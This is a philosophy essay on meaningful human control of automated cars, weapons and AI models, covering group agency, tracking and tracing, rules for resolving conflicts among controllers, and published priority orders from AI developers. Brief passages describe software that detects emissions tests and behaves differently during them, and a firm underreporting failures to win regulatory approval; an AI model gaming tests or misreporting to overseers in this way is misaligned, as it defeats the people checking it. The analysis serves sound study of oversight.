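French's account relies on a company's official structure, which doesn't always show how its people make decisions. Suppose the carmaker's written policy puts safety before release dates, but its engineers receive bonuses for meeting the dates and nothing for raising a concern. The engineers also choose how high the estimated probability that the road is clear must be before the car pulls out.

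One could test what the cars track by varying the policy and the bonuses separately. If a stricter policy does not change the engineers' settings but smaller bonuses make the cars more cautious, the cars are tracking the incentive rather than the written policy.

It is harder to say whether the safety policy or the bonus scheme reflects the *company's* reason. If the board adopted both through the same procedure, the company is committed to both and has failed to make them consistent. If sales managers introduced the bonuses on their own, then on French's account the policy is still the company's, while the bonuses express the aims of some of its staff. List's argument from explanation supports treating the incentive as the company's reason in both cases. If we can predict what the company does only by supposing that it wants to meet its dates, then it wants to meet them, regardless of the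 policy it has published.

Volkswagen's diesel scandal, which became public in 2015, is a real case of such a divergence. Software in the cars recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them, while the company advertised its diesels as clean. The cars responded precisely to the aim of passing the tests and hardly at all to the advertised aim of clean exhaust. An individualist will attribute the aim of passing the tests to the engineers and managers involved. A believer in group agents has to ask how far up the company that aim went and whether people acted on it as company business.

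A company therefore can't show that it controls a system merely by producing a policy the system should have followed, and such a policy doesn't always let the company disown what the system did. Pettit allows that a group may sometimes tolerate an inconsistency, openly or secretly, but he thinks it can't do so in general and remain an effective agent. The more a company's conduct departs from its policies, the less a system could track as the company's view.

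### When a state has a rule but no agreed reason

Governments face the discursive dilemma over time. In Pettit's example, a political party decides in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on other things. Different majorities may favour holding taxes down, spending more on defence and spending more on other things, although the party can't do all three unless it borrows. An AI system that drafted budgets for such a party in government could not satisfy all three votes. The party itself would have to decide which of its commitments to revise.

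Parliaments also differ in how they connect decisions with reasons. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deliberative democracy is ambiguous here. After debating the premises, members might vote directly on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and accept whatever follows.

Members of a group often agree on a decision without agreeing on any of the premises behind it. Suppose a city council lowers a speed limit to 30 because some members want to protect children, some want less noise and some want cleaner air. The city then has a rule but may have no single reason for it. If designers want an automated car to track the purpose of the limit as well as the limit itself, then they, rather than the city, have to choose one of the members' purposes.

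If someone later proposes lifting the limit at night, when no children are about but noise disturbs people most, the council has to decide how much each purpose matters. Its answer may give the city a reason it didn't have when it adopted the limit.

### The reasons a company acts on and the reasons it has

We have so far treated a company's reasons as the considerations that its procedure or conduct shows it acts on. Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the tracking criterion should be about *normative reasons*, the facts that count in favour of acting, rather than *motivating reasons*, the considerations for which someone acts. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. That is her motivating reason, but if the day stays dry, she had no normative reason to take it.

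Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order plans, intentions, values and norms on a proximity scale and call them all "reasons". Veluwenkamp objects that none of them is strictly a reason, and that designers need to know which of them a system should respond to, because they can conflict. He keeps the scale but wants to arrange normative reasons on it. A driver can be mistaken about a distal reason, such as what would help her career, as easily as about a proximal one, such as whether this turning leads off the motorway.

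His argument goes back to Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, from which tracking came. An addict with an irresistible craving has motivating reasons, because she wants a high and believes that the drug will give her one. She acts on these reasons effectively, but she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, she would have it. The theory must therefore concern normative reasons, and since meaningful human control owes part of its plausibility to the theory, tracking must concern them too.

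If tracking concerns normative reasons, a weapon that a commander knowingly uses for an unlawful attack fails the criterion, because it does not respond to the facts that count against the attack. This reading would reverse Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict that the commander has meaningful control over the weapon.

A machine that carries out people's intentions will also carry out their mistakes. Someone who accepts what Veluwenkamp says about the addict could still resist the conclusion about machines by arguing that the people and the machine form one mechanism, so perhaps the people can respond to good reasons while the machine does what they intend. But this works only as long as the people get things right.

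In the three directors' case, the normative reading makes P a matter of fact. If the update is dangerous in rain, that is a reason not to release it, however the board votes. The majority for P is only evidence, and here it is misleading. Q differs because somebody's decision makes it true that rain is permitted. A company's procedures therefore still matter where its decisions create or remove reasons, as when it grants a permission or signs a contract, but they matter less where a decision only records what people believe about the world. In the company with the bonuses, neither the written policy nor the incentive determines how certain a car should be before it pulls out.

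### Whose reason is it?

Veluwenkamp's other argument concerns the use of tracking to assign responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that identifying whose reasons a system responds to helps determine which agents control it, and to what extent. This assumes that reasons belong to particular agents.

Some reasons refer to the agent who has them. If I should visit a woman because she is *my* mother, my reason is *agent-relative*, and a stranger doesn't share it. If I should visit her because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, my reason is *agent-neutral*, and anyone who could produce as much happiness has an equally strong reason to do so. Classical utilitarianism and many other versions of consequentialism hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Many deontologists disagree. They think that I have a reason not to commit a theft myself, even if it would prevent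 several thefts by other people.

Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. On the account of Santoni de Sio, van den Hoven and Mecacci, tracking plays an important part in this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking can't play that part, because the operator's reasons are also the designer's reasons and everyone else's.
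4. The account is therefore incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

He defends the opening premise by imagining a rule that counts a military drone as under meaningful human control whenever it chooses the option with the fewest casualties. The rule's aim might be admirable, but it wouldn't help us find out who was responsible if the drone killed someone unjustly. People who worry about responsibility gaps want someone to be responsible, and they want to know who it is.

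Suppose an automated car slows down near a school because it might injure a child. The manufacturer and the state both have that reason. To discover which of them the car tracks, we would have to change the reasons of one while holding the other's fixed. We can't do that here, because if the children go home, the reason disappears for both. If all reasons are like this one, no test of the car's responses to reasons can show that the company rather than the state is its controller. The company can act on the reason by sending out a software update, and the state can act on it by passing a law. That difference may help us divide responsibility between them, but we would then be relying on their powers rather than on tracking.

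Veluwenkamp describes three ways out, each of which asks something different of a collective.

A defender of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp sees this as a drawback because it makes a theory of control depend on rejecting a large family of moral theories, although he notes that many people in the debate already write as if reasons were agent-relative. On this view, a company can be a controller only if it has reasons that nobody else has.

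A defender could also return to motivating reasons. These are states of someone's mind, so they belong to a particular agent whatever the true moral theory is. A manufacturer may want the car to slow down near schools to avoid lawsuits, while the state wants fewer injured children, and either motive could change without the other. The account would then lose the support of theories of individual responsibility and need a new justification. It would also require companies to have beliefs and aims, or something that works like them, so it would depend on the argument that groups can be agents.

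Veluwenkamp thinks the most plausible solution is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility. Tracking would require only that the system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, regardless of who shares them, and tracing alone would determine who is in control and responsible. On this view, a system that follows a company's reasons does not thereby make the company a controller. The company would have to meet the tracing criterion, which the original definition reserves for human beings.

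Four years later, Baum and colleagues pointed out that reasons reach an AI agent through its principal's roles, which gives defenders of agent-relative reasons a possible answer. Suppose a carmaker, but not the state, has promised a buyer not to share the car's location data. If the buyer releases the carmaker from the promise and the car begins to share the data, the car has responded to a change in the carmaker's reasons, not the state's. A thoroughgoing utilitarian won't accept this description, because on their view the promise matters only through its effects on people's happiness, which everyone has the same reason to care about.

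## Whose reasons prevail when controllers disagree?

Suppose a carmaker has promised a buyer not to share her car's location data, and a court then orders the carmaker to give the data to the police. The promise is a reason to keep the data private and the order is a reason to share it, but the car's software can't act on both. If one system can have several controllers, we need an account of what it should do when they disagree.

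Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch one as an example. It relies on their proximity scale, which orders reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour, and it consists of two rules:

1. Act on a reason only if no more distal reason conflicts with it.
2. Of the reasons that pass, act on the most proximal.

We can list the reasons from r₁, the most proximal, to rₙ, the most distal. The system crosses out every reason that conflicts with one further down the list, and acts on the first reason left. Nothing is more distal than rₙ, so rₙ is never crossed out. The system can only act on reasons compatible with rₙ, which gives whoever holds it a veto. But when there is no conflict, the system acts on r₁, so the person nearest the machine makes most of the decisions.

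### Lucy and John

Lucy is driving home through dense fog. Her car has an autopilot, but she dislikes technology and steers by hand. A wrecked car she can't see is blocking her lane. Her car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around the wreck. Lucy then pulls over to find out what happened.

Her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. The plan is more distal, so rule 1 removes the intention. Until then, the car let her steer because this did not conflict with any more distal reason. If the law had banned manual driving as unsafe, the car would not have let her steer at all.

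Her neighbour John takes the same route at about the same time, with the autopilot driving. His car slows down at the wreck and starts to pull over. John knows he ought to help, but he is tired and wants to go home, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The steering wheel goes loose and the pedals stop working. The car parks itself with its hazard lights on and calls the emergency services, while a voice tells John to put on his safety vest and help.

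John's wish to accelerate conflicts with the legal duty to rescue, and for the moment his plan to go home does too. Both are more proximal than the duty, so Rule 1 removes them and the car acts on the duty.

Lucy's plan to drive straight conflicts with her wish to get home safely, but she doesn't know this because she is unaware of the obstacle. To apply the rules, a system therefore needs accurate information about the road as well as a list of reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider the objection that no machine understands reasons well enough to notice such conflicts. They reply that the system includes people, roads and institutions, so the device needn't do all the understanding. This reply works for Lucy, because her car's designers could work out in advance that people who want to get home safely don't want to hit things. Her car only has to detect an obstacle. John's car has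 to recognise an accident and judge that someone may need help, which is harder to prepare for.

### Two ways to favour the driver

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that their rules put safety and society's regulations ahead of individual freedom. They say a different policy could give some proximal reasons priority over distal ones, which would leave users with more control.

The simplest such policy reverses rule 1, so that the more proximal reason takes priority in every conflict. John then drives home, but Lucy's car follows her steering into the wreck, which she badly wants to avoid.

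The reversed rule fails in Lucy's case because the proximity scale ranks one person's reasons against each other as well as against other people's. Two of Lucy's own reasons conflict, whereas John's reasons conflict with the legislature's. A designer could handle these cases separately by giving the driver's reasons priority over everyone else's and, among the driver's own reasons, giving priority to the more distal one.

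| Policy | Lucy's car | John's car |
|---|---|---|
| The more distal reason wins | Swerves around the wreck | Stops so that he can help |
| The more proximal reason wins | Hits the wreck | Drives on |
| The driver beats others, and the driver's plans beat the driver's impulses | Swerves around the wreck | Drives on |

Under the last policy, the car protects people from their own mistakes without giving the state the final decision. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't claim that their scale answers the moral question of whether John should be free to drive on, and they say they aren't campaigning for cars that force their owners to help.

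### Distance is not authority

A reason's proximity describes how it influences a system, not whether the person who holds it is entitled to decide. Suppose a police officer waves a car through a red light. Her signal is about as proximal as a reason can be, while the requirement to stop at red lights is old and general, so a car that followed the two rules would remain stopped. A human driver would go, because traffic codes commonly rank an officer's signal above the lights. If we instead treat the whole traffic code, including the part about officers, as the distal reason, it doesn't conflict with her signal. But then her signal prevails because the code gives her authority, not because of how proximal or distal either reason is.

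The rules can also favour a company over its customer for no good reason. Suppose a manufacturer has a ten-year plan to collect driving data, and a buyer switches the collection off. The plan is more distal than her decision, so it prevails under rule 1, even though it was up to her whether to consent.

In their original paper, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hoped the scale would give designers an objective framework for prioritising reasons. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) later described proximity as a "fairly normative" unit of measurement in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*. If so, designers have to make some of the moral judgements that the scale was supposed to organise before they can use it to decide whose reasons should prevail.

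The two rules also let the most distal agent prevail when that agent is wrong. Suppose a road authority orders cars to follow a diversion that leads into a flooded underpass. A passenger sees the water and tells the car to stop, but rule 1 removes her instruction because it conflicts with a more distal one. A defender of the rules can say that the authority's even more distal reason, to keep people safe, overrides the diversion, but this helps only if the car can compare the order with that reason.

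A further problem arises when an overriding reason is itself overruled. Suppose a carsick passenger in a robotaxi wants to go at 25 km/h, the taxi company's timetable requires 50, and the law sets a limit of 30. Rule 1 removes the timetable because it conflicts with the law. It also removes the passenger's wish, which is legal but conflicts with the more distal timetable. Only the speed limit is left, so the car may ignore the passenger because of a demand that the company had no right to make.

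A different difficulty arises when the agents are at the same distance. Suppose one state requires the maker of an AI assistant to keep records of conversations for a year, and another requires it to delete them after 30 days. The maker runs a single service for both countries. Neither law is more proximal or distal than the other, so rule 1 removes neither and rule 2 gives no way to choose between them. The maker could run a separate service for each country under that country's law, which would settle most cases, but not a conversation that includes a user from each country.

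### Pedestrians, drivers, designers and the road authority

Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio try a more elaborate rule on a zebra crossing. They arrange the controllers in a pyramid with four levels:

- Level 1: pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users
- Level 2: drivers and passengers
- Level 3: the designers who work for the vehicle manufacturer
- Level 4: the road authority, which stands for the law and the values of society

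The system responds to the lowest level whose reasons fit those of the higher levels, but it counts only those higher levels that themselves comply with everything above them. This qualification helps the carsick passenger. The company's timetable breaks the law, so it no longer counts against her, and the car drives at 25. (In a later summary of their rule, Mecacci and colleagues write that the system doesn't uphold reasons that collide with those of *any* higher level. Taken literally, that would bring the problem back.)

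By default the system responds to level 1, so when a pedestrian lawfully steps onto the crossing, the cars stop. If a driver doesn't want to stop, the car takes control from him and stops. If a pedestrian loiters on the crossing to hold up automated cars for fun, she conflicts with the higher levels and loses her control over the traffic and her priority to the people in the cars. They can honk, steer carefully around her or leave the car to its programmed behaviour. They still can't run her over, because the designers' limits and the law continue to bind them.

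Pedestrians and drivers are about equally proximal to what happens at the crossing. Mecacci and colleagues acknowledge that they break this tie with a normative decision, putting pedestrians first because pedestrians are more vulnerable and suffer more when they lack control. This is sensible, but it requires someone with the standing to make that decision. A road authority can rank pedestrians above drivers, but two states with incompatible laws may have no common authority above them.

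They also consider the objection that pedestrians would always prefer slower cars, so drivers would never have any freedom. They answer that people care about things besides safety, and that a sensitive system might allow some speeding where the risk is low. This answer doesn't fit their rule. Speeding breaks the road authority's law, so a driver's wish to speed conflicts with level 4 however quiet the street is. To allow it, the car would have to follow the purpose of the limit rather than the limit itself.

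A controller also has to satisfy tracing. Mecacci and colleagues want designers to ensure that the system never responds to the reasons of people who fail this criterion, but they leave open how well a pedestrian can meet it. A six-year-old on the crossing surely can't, since she doesn't understand the car or her own part in controlling it. The car must still stop for her, but it then responds to other people's reasons for protecting her, not to her own.

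Mecacci and colleagues say more about authority when they discuss who may bend the traffic rules. If a manufacturer designs its cars to speed wherever human drivers usually speed, it has in effect legalised speeding there. It has the power to do this but not the right, because it isn't subject to public control. If speed limiters and similar devices instead force everyone to obey, human control may move rather than shrink, passing from individuals to what Mecacci and colleagues call a supra-individual agent, such as the state. Citizens can therefore lose control as the state gains it. Mecacci and colleagues hope to avoid this trade-off by counting everyone as a controller while their interests are aligned, but that doesn't resolve cases where interests conflict.

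### A convoy with one leader

*Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) had already described a conflict between two controllers who both hold distal reasons. In a platoon, automated trucks follow a leader at very short distances to save fuel. At 80 km/h, a gap of 0.3 seconds puts a truck about 7 metres behind the one ahead. The driver of a following truck can see little of the road, and drivers sometimes need more than 30 seconds to prepare to take over.

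In their story, a platoon has to deliver cargo from Eindhoven to Rotterdam's Europort. The leader has had bad experiences with the signposted exit and secretly decides to take the next one. Some of the drivers behind him notice, grab the wheel and leave at the correct exit. The others follow the leader and are stranded in a provincial town. The company's chief executive fires all the drivers who arrive late, because each had a steering wheel and could have turned it.

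Calvert and colleagues think he is unfair. The leader had meaningful control of the platoon, because the trucks followed both his plan and his steering, and he understood what he was doing and that others would hold him responsible. The drivers who got lost did not have meaningful control, because they wanted to go to Rotterdam and their trucks tracked the leader's plan instead. Calvert and colleagues conclude that the drivers who reached Rotterdam weren't in meaningful control either. Their trucks responded when they turned the wheel, but would have carried them past the exit if they had been looking elsewhere, so they got the right result partly by luck.

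The leader and the followers each had a plan for the journey, and the plans were about equally distal. Calvert and colleagues suggest dividing control by truck. The leader would control each truck as long as his reasons were compatible with those of its driver. Otherwise, the truck would switch to its own driver's reasons. The truck would also have to make the turn itself, because handing the wheel to a driver who needs half a minute to prepare would be dangerous. They conclude that more automation can increase human control.

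This solution requires the truck to have access to both plans, but the leader hid his because he was afraid of losing face. Calvert and colleagues therefore recommend making the relevant reasons as available as possible to the system. The company wanted the cargo at Europort, but that aim would not have settled the dispute in time. The leader presumably thought his route would get there, and the conflict became clear only when the detour failed.

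### Weighing reasons instead of ranking them

In all these schemes, one controller's reason overrides the others when they conflict. Designers could instead score each of the car's possible actions by how well it fits everyone's reasons. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) takes a similar approach to evaluating a car's possible paths. An example with invented numbers shows what changes when several controllers' scores are added.

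A car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. Each option gets a score from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the reasons of three parties:

| Option | Road authority | Passenger | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Cross the line and leave plenty of room | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 8 | 9 | 1 |

If all three parties count equally, the averages are 6, 7 and 6, and the car crosses the line. If the road authority counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the totals are 7, 6 and 6.5, and the car stays behind. If the authority's weight is *w* and the other two share the rest equally, staying behind scores 4 + 6*w* and crossing the line scores 9 − 6*w*. The two scores are equal when *w* is 5/12, or about 0.42, so a small change in weight near that point can reverse the car's decision.

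Scoring allows two parties with strong reasons to outweigh a third, which a strict ranking does not. However, a change in one party's reasons alters the car's behaviour only if it moves the total past a threshold. When the authority counts for half, the passenger could become more impatient, so that her score for staying behind falls from 2 to 1, and the car would still stay behind. Her reasons still count towards the total, but her change of mind has no visible effect. Designers would probably want some limits that no score can outweigh, because otherwise enough impatient passengers might justify endangering a cyclist. Whoever chooses the weights also has a great deal of control over everyone else's influence.

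The simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared traded control, in which the driver and the automation take turns steering, with haptic shared control, in which both steer at once. With shared control, a disagreement needn't end with one side taking over. The driver feels the car's resistance and can push harder or give way.

### When controllers change one another's reasons

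A ranking or a set of weights treats each controller's reasons as already fixed. In practice, controllers influence one another. A company that calls its driver assistance "Autopilot" may lead drivers to expect too much of it, and a regulator may rely on the company's own data to decide what the car is allowed to do. The following graph is an illustration of these influences, not a model from the literature:

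```
             rules
STATE ------------------> COMPANY ---- software ----> CAR
  ^   <------------------    |                         ^
  |       safety data        | marketing               |
  |                          v                         |
  +-- votes, complaints -- DRIVER ---- steering -------+
```

On a single line, the state is furthest from the car and the driver is nearest. In the graph, the company influences the car through its software, through what drivers believe, and through what the state knows. The influences also form loops, so no agent is simply at the start of the chain.

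Suppose a regulator will approve night driving if a car fails less than once in 10,000 kilometres. The car actually fails at twice that rate, but the company reports only a quarter of the failures, so the regulator approves it. The car would stop driving at night if the state withdrew permission, so someone who tested it only by changing the state's rule would conclude that it tracks the state. But the state's reason for the rule was to keep unreliable cars off the road at night, and the car doesn't respond to that reason because the company underreported the failures. To discover this, the tester would also have to change the safety data and see whether the state's decision changed.

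Several richer models include influences like these. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) builds on a 2020 paper by Calvert and Mecacci that classified the components of tracking and tracing and combined them with the proximity scale. Calvert's framework has three layers. The inner layer contains the machine and its user, sometimes with a remote supervisor. The middle layer contains the designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the machine's surroundings. The outer layer contains government, regulators and society.

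Calvert also includes distal updates, such as new software or a refresher course for the user. Society can pressure regulators, designers and users to make such changes, often after the system has behaved badly in public. The system therefore influences society as well as being influenced by it, which the two-rule algorithm doesn't represent.

Calvert derived this framework, and the nine principles behind it, from research on weapons, automated driving and healthcare. He offers it as a guide for designers and reports no trial on a working system. The framework helps designers identify the controllers and how each can act, but it doesn't rank the controllers. For an AI system that diagnoses patients, for instance, Calvert says designers must specify whether physicians, hospitals or the system's provider hold ultimate responsibility, but he leaves the choice to them.

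Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) extend the map in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*. They put a critical situation, with its human and machine, at the knot of a bow tie, surrounded by widening layers of organisations, societies and finally the whole planet. The situation's causes are on the left and its consequences on the right. They illustrate the passage from left to right with rules of engagement. Societies and organisations write the rules, then train soldiers in them or build them into machines. Someone applies them in a particular situation, and a court may judge the result afterwards.

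The people who wrote the rules have *indirect control*, because they can't react to the situation. A president who watches an operation from the White House and can call it off has direct control over the same kind of event. Flemisch and colleagues argue that indirect control weakens as time passes and systems become more complex, until most people would no longer call it control. So an agent can have the most distal reason in the system, and win every conflict under the two-rule algorithm, while having very little control over what happens.

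Their map treats authority as separate from ability, autonomy and responsibility. In their view, we should attribute meaningful control to people, and hold them accountable for it, only if they have enough ability, autonomy and authority to control the situation. Proximity does not account for authority. However, the map is qualitative and contains no measurements or procedure for settling a conflict.

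Flemisch and colleagues also discuss the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which trading bots helped to cause. Each bot may have followed its owner's reasons quite well, but nobody's reasons explain the crash. Ranking the owners would not have helped, because their bots were reacting to one another rather than each receiving conflicting instructions from several owners.

### The order that AI developers have published

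Developers of general-purpose AI models have to rank controllers in practice. A model may receive instructions from the developer that trained it, a business customer that built a product with it, and the person who uses that product. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents that explain how their models should handle conflicts among the three.

The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describe a chain of command. OpenAI's most basic rules come first, and neither customers nor users can change them. Other rules that OpenAI controls come next, followed by the instructions of business customers, whom OpenAI calls developers, and then those of users. Defaults that the model can drop when the context calls for it come last. OpenAI ranks each rule as well as each party, and it ranks many of its own rules low so that customers or users can change them.

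Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also puts Anthropic first, business customers ("operators") second and users third, but says the order isn't strict. An operator can restrict Claude to questions about cooking, for example, but can't turn it against users. Even then, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and direct them to emergency services if someone's life is in danger. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests from Anthropic itself, but not to undermine Anthropic's ability to oversee and stop it.

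If a user asks the cooking assistant for help with a tax return, both documents let the business customer's restriction prevail. In ordinary cases like this, the more distant party wins, as it does under the two-rule algorithm. But the companies reach this result by assigning roles rather than measuring distance. Roles make exceptions easier to state, because a company can specify what an operator may ask for and what a user may always expect. Neither document gives a state its own rank. Laws affect the model through the developer's rules and the legal duties of the businesses and people who use it.

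A published order of priority describes what the developer intends, but the model may not follow it. To test this, one could give the model conflicting instructions from a customer and a user, then vary each while keeping the other fixed. If the model's answers change with the user's wishes on matters that the order reserves for the customer, the user has more control than the developer meant to allow.

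## Can a collective meet the tracing condition?

An AI model that follows its developer's order of priority tracks the developer's reasons, but the developer is its controller only if the tracing condition also holds. That condition requires at least one human who both understands the system and expects to answer for it. If we count a company as meeting the condition whenever one of its employees does, it isn't clear what we add by calling the company a controller, since the employee alone satisfies the condition.

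The company's part depends on how we read the condition:

- On the *single-person* reading, one human must both understand the system and accept responsibility for it.
- On the *divided* reading, one member of an organisation may understand the system while another accepts responsibility.
- On the *group-agent* reading, the organisation itself may do both.

### The programmers and the commanders

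In the weapon example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the programmers know the weapon's limits and the commanders accept responsibility for its use, but nobody does both. Under the divided reading, this weapon would meet the tracing condition. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap, so they can't have meant the divided reading.

They seem right to reject it. The commanders have accepted responsibility for a weapon they believe is better than it is. They see no danger, so they have no reason to hold it back. The programmers see the danger but think dealing with it is somebody else's job. Even when the two groups are considered together, no one is both able and motivated to prevent the harm, and tracing is meant to ensure that someone is.

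Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's later wording, the same "(group of) persons", can easily be read as allowing different people to meet the two requirements of tracing. If we count the programmers and the commanders as one group, that group has both the technical understanding and the moral awareness required, so the weapon meets the condition. A group must therefore be more than a list of people to satisfy tracing.

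One plausible requirement is that what some members know should affect what the others do. Suppose the weapon can't tell an ambulance from an army lorry in the dark, and compare three armies that own it:

| What happens in the army | Single-person reading | Divided reading | Group-agent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmers know about the fault and tell nobody. The commanders accept responsibility. | Not met | Met | Not met |
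| One engineer knows about the fault and expects people to blame her for it, but nobody acts on her warnings. | Met | Met | Not met |
| The programmers' tests lead to a ban on night launches. The commanders accept responsibility and obey the ban without knowing the reason for it. | Not met | Met | Perhaps met |

The engineer meets the single-person reading as worded, but she can't prevent the harm, so the ambulances are no safer. That reading therefore needs to require some authority as well as understanding. In the army with the ban, the ambulances are safe at night although no individual both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. If we want to say that this army understands its weapon, we need an account of how an organisation can understand anything.

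### What a company can know

Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, supplies much of the argument that a collective can meet the tracing condition, although she writes about corporations in general, not their machines. She argues that corporations act from their own reasons-responsive mechanisms, and that when they do, they act freely and are morally responsible. Tracking and tracing derive from Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions, reasons-responsiveness and ownership. If Hess is right, a company can meet those two conditions, and it would be odd to insist that only an individual can meet the tracing condition.

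On Hess's account, a company has a *rational point of view*, a set of commitments about what is true and what matters that guides its members' work. The members needn't share these commitments or even know that they are following them, as long as they would have acted differently without them. The argument from the discursive dilemma starts from what members believe and how they vote, whereas Hess starts from what they do. A company can acquire a commitment through a formal decision, through a decision spread over several departments, none of which sees the whole, or through habits that become part of its culture. She thinks that companies can't do without decisions spread over departments, because the specialists who contribute to a decision rarely have time to meet.

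Hess also explains when a company, and not just someone who works there, has discovered that one of its practices harms the environment. The company has discovered the harm if an employee notices it and changes what she and others do about it, guided at least partly by the company's existing commitments. If she notices the harm but does nothing, only she has discovered it. On this account, because nobody acts on the engineer's warnings, her army hasn't discovered the fault in its weapon.

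Hess thinks that a company can discover a harm without any member realizing it has done so. The company's records gradually document the damage, costs turn up in different places, and people respond bit by bit until the company returns to good practice. This would be the purest case of satisfying the group-agent reading, because the company would understand something that none of its members did.

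A company that returns to good practice over several years may have learned from its mistakes, but this is probably too slow for controlling an AI system. A system that makes thousands of decisions a day can do a great deal of harm in the meantime, so the company's understanding has to affect its decisions quickly enough to prevent that harm.

Responsibility requires more than knowledge. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives three conditions that make an agent fit to be held responsible:

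- *Moral agency*: it acts on beliefs and goals, can judge its choices as right or wrong, and can let those judgements guide it.
- *Relevant information*: it has what it needs to make these judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- *Free choice*: it has the freedom and control that its choices require.

The condition about information closely resembles the first half of tracing, and "reasonable access" means roughly the same as "in a position to understand". The condition about moral agency requires more than the second half of tracing. For example, a company that insures itself against lawsuits understands that others may blame it, but it may have no procedure for asking whether they would be right.

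Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm come closer to the second half of the condition in *A Second-Personal Account of Corporate Moral Agency*. They draw on Stephen Darwall's view that morality depends on the demands people have the standing to make of one another. On their account, a corporation must be able to recognise its authority relations with other moral agents. For example, two companies might each pay a man whom their delivery robot has knocked over. One records the payment as a running cost, like a parking fine. The other treats his complaint as coming from someone entitled to an answer, so it finds out what happened and tells him. Both companies expect blame, but only the second shows that it understands why the man may blame it.

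List also warns that when individuals' responsibility falls short of the harm, wanting to hold the group responsible for the rest doesn't prove that the group can bear responsibility. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that injures people although no pedestrian, police officer or official did anything wrong. The crowd isn't organised enough to be responsible, so nobody is. Similarly, we can't conclude that an army controls its weapon just because neither the programmers nor the commanders do, since the army must itself have the right capacities.

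List thinks that well-organised corporations often have mechanisms for responding to moral reasons, such as compliance departments and ethics committees. These make a company what Pettit calls *conversable*, meaning that we can challenge its actions with moral reasons and get reasons back. One of List's referees objected that a company may respond to reasons only because its members do. List replies that it matters only whether the company responds, not how.

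### Can a company that feels nothing be to blame?

Amy Sepinwall, who writes on law and business ethics, has objected that we can properly blame only those who can feel guilt, and that corporations can't feel anything. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) discusses Baddorf's version of the objection, in which blame expresses resentment and is meant to make offenders realise what they have done to us. On this view, a company can apologise, but it can't be pained by realising what it has done.

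In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) accept that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt and indignation of its own, so a director's shame about what the company did isn't enough. But they argue that a company can have counterparts of these attitudes that play the same part in its conduct.

A person who feels guilty tends to stop what she was doing, admit it, make amends and watch herself afterwards. A company that learns that its software has injured someone could likewise withdraw the software, tell the victims, compensate them and change its tests. It could keep the new tests after everyone who felt bad about the accident had left. It might show indignation by refusing to work with even the cheapest supplier if that supplier had hidden a fault. If it did these things only when a court or a newspaper was watching, we would have good reason to call its guilt a pretence.

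Courtenage makes two further replies. The first is that consciousness isn't enough for responsibility, because young children and people with dementia are conscious and we don't usually hold them responsible. This misses the objection, which is only that consciousness is necessary. His second reply is that people blame companies all the time, knowing that companies aren't conscious. That shows the practice exists but doesn't justify it. He does usefully observe, though, that customers who boycott a company turn their anger into lost sales, which the company can register even though it can't register anger.

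Tracing cannot avoid this dispute, even though it does not require a controller to feel anything, because it requires the controller to understand that others may *rightly* blame it. If Sepinwall is correct, nobody can rightly blame a company, and a company that thought otherwise would be mistaken. The group-agent reading therefore needs something like Björnsson and Hess's reply to succeed. The reply is convincing if the point of blame is to make an agent answer for a harm and change its ways, but much less convincing if the point is that the wrongdoer should suffer. The first purpose seems more relevant here because tracing exists mainly to prevent harm, though someone who thinks blame is essentially about suffering has no reason to agree.

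### Do a company's aims belong to it?

A company might also fail the tracing condition because its aims come from other people. Its founders write its articles, its owners choose its directors, and the law limits what it can do. Philosophers also disagree about which side has to prove its case. Courtenage says there is a general consensus that suitably organised collectives can be responsible, whereas Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), describe the opposite as the standard view.

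Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, adapt arguments about groups to robots. They rely on Alfred Mele's theory, in which autonomy depends on how an agent came to have its values as well as what it can do with them. If someone planted a completely new set of values in a woman overnight, she might reason perfectly well from then on, but on a theory like Mele's, her history can still undermine her autonomy. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a robot with every capacity for moral agency would have a history of this kind, since engineers made it what it is. If founders and owners shape a company the way engineers shape a robot, the company isn't autonomous either.

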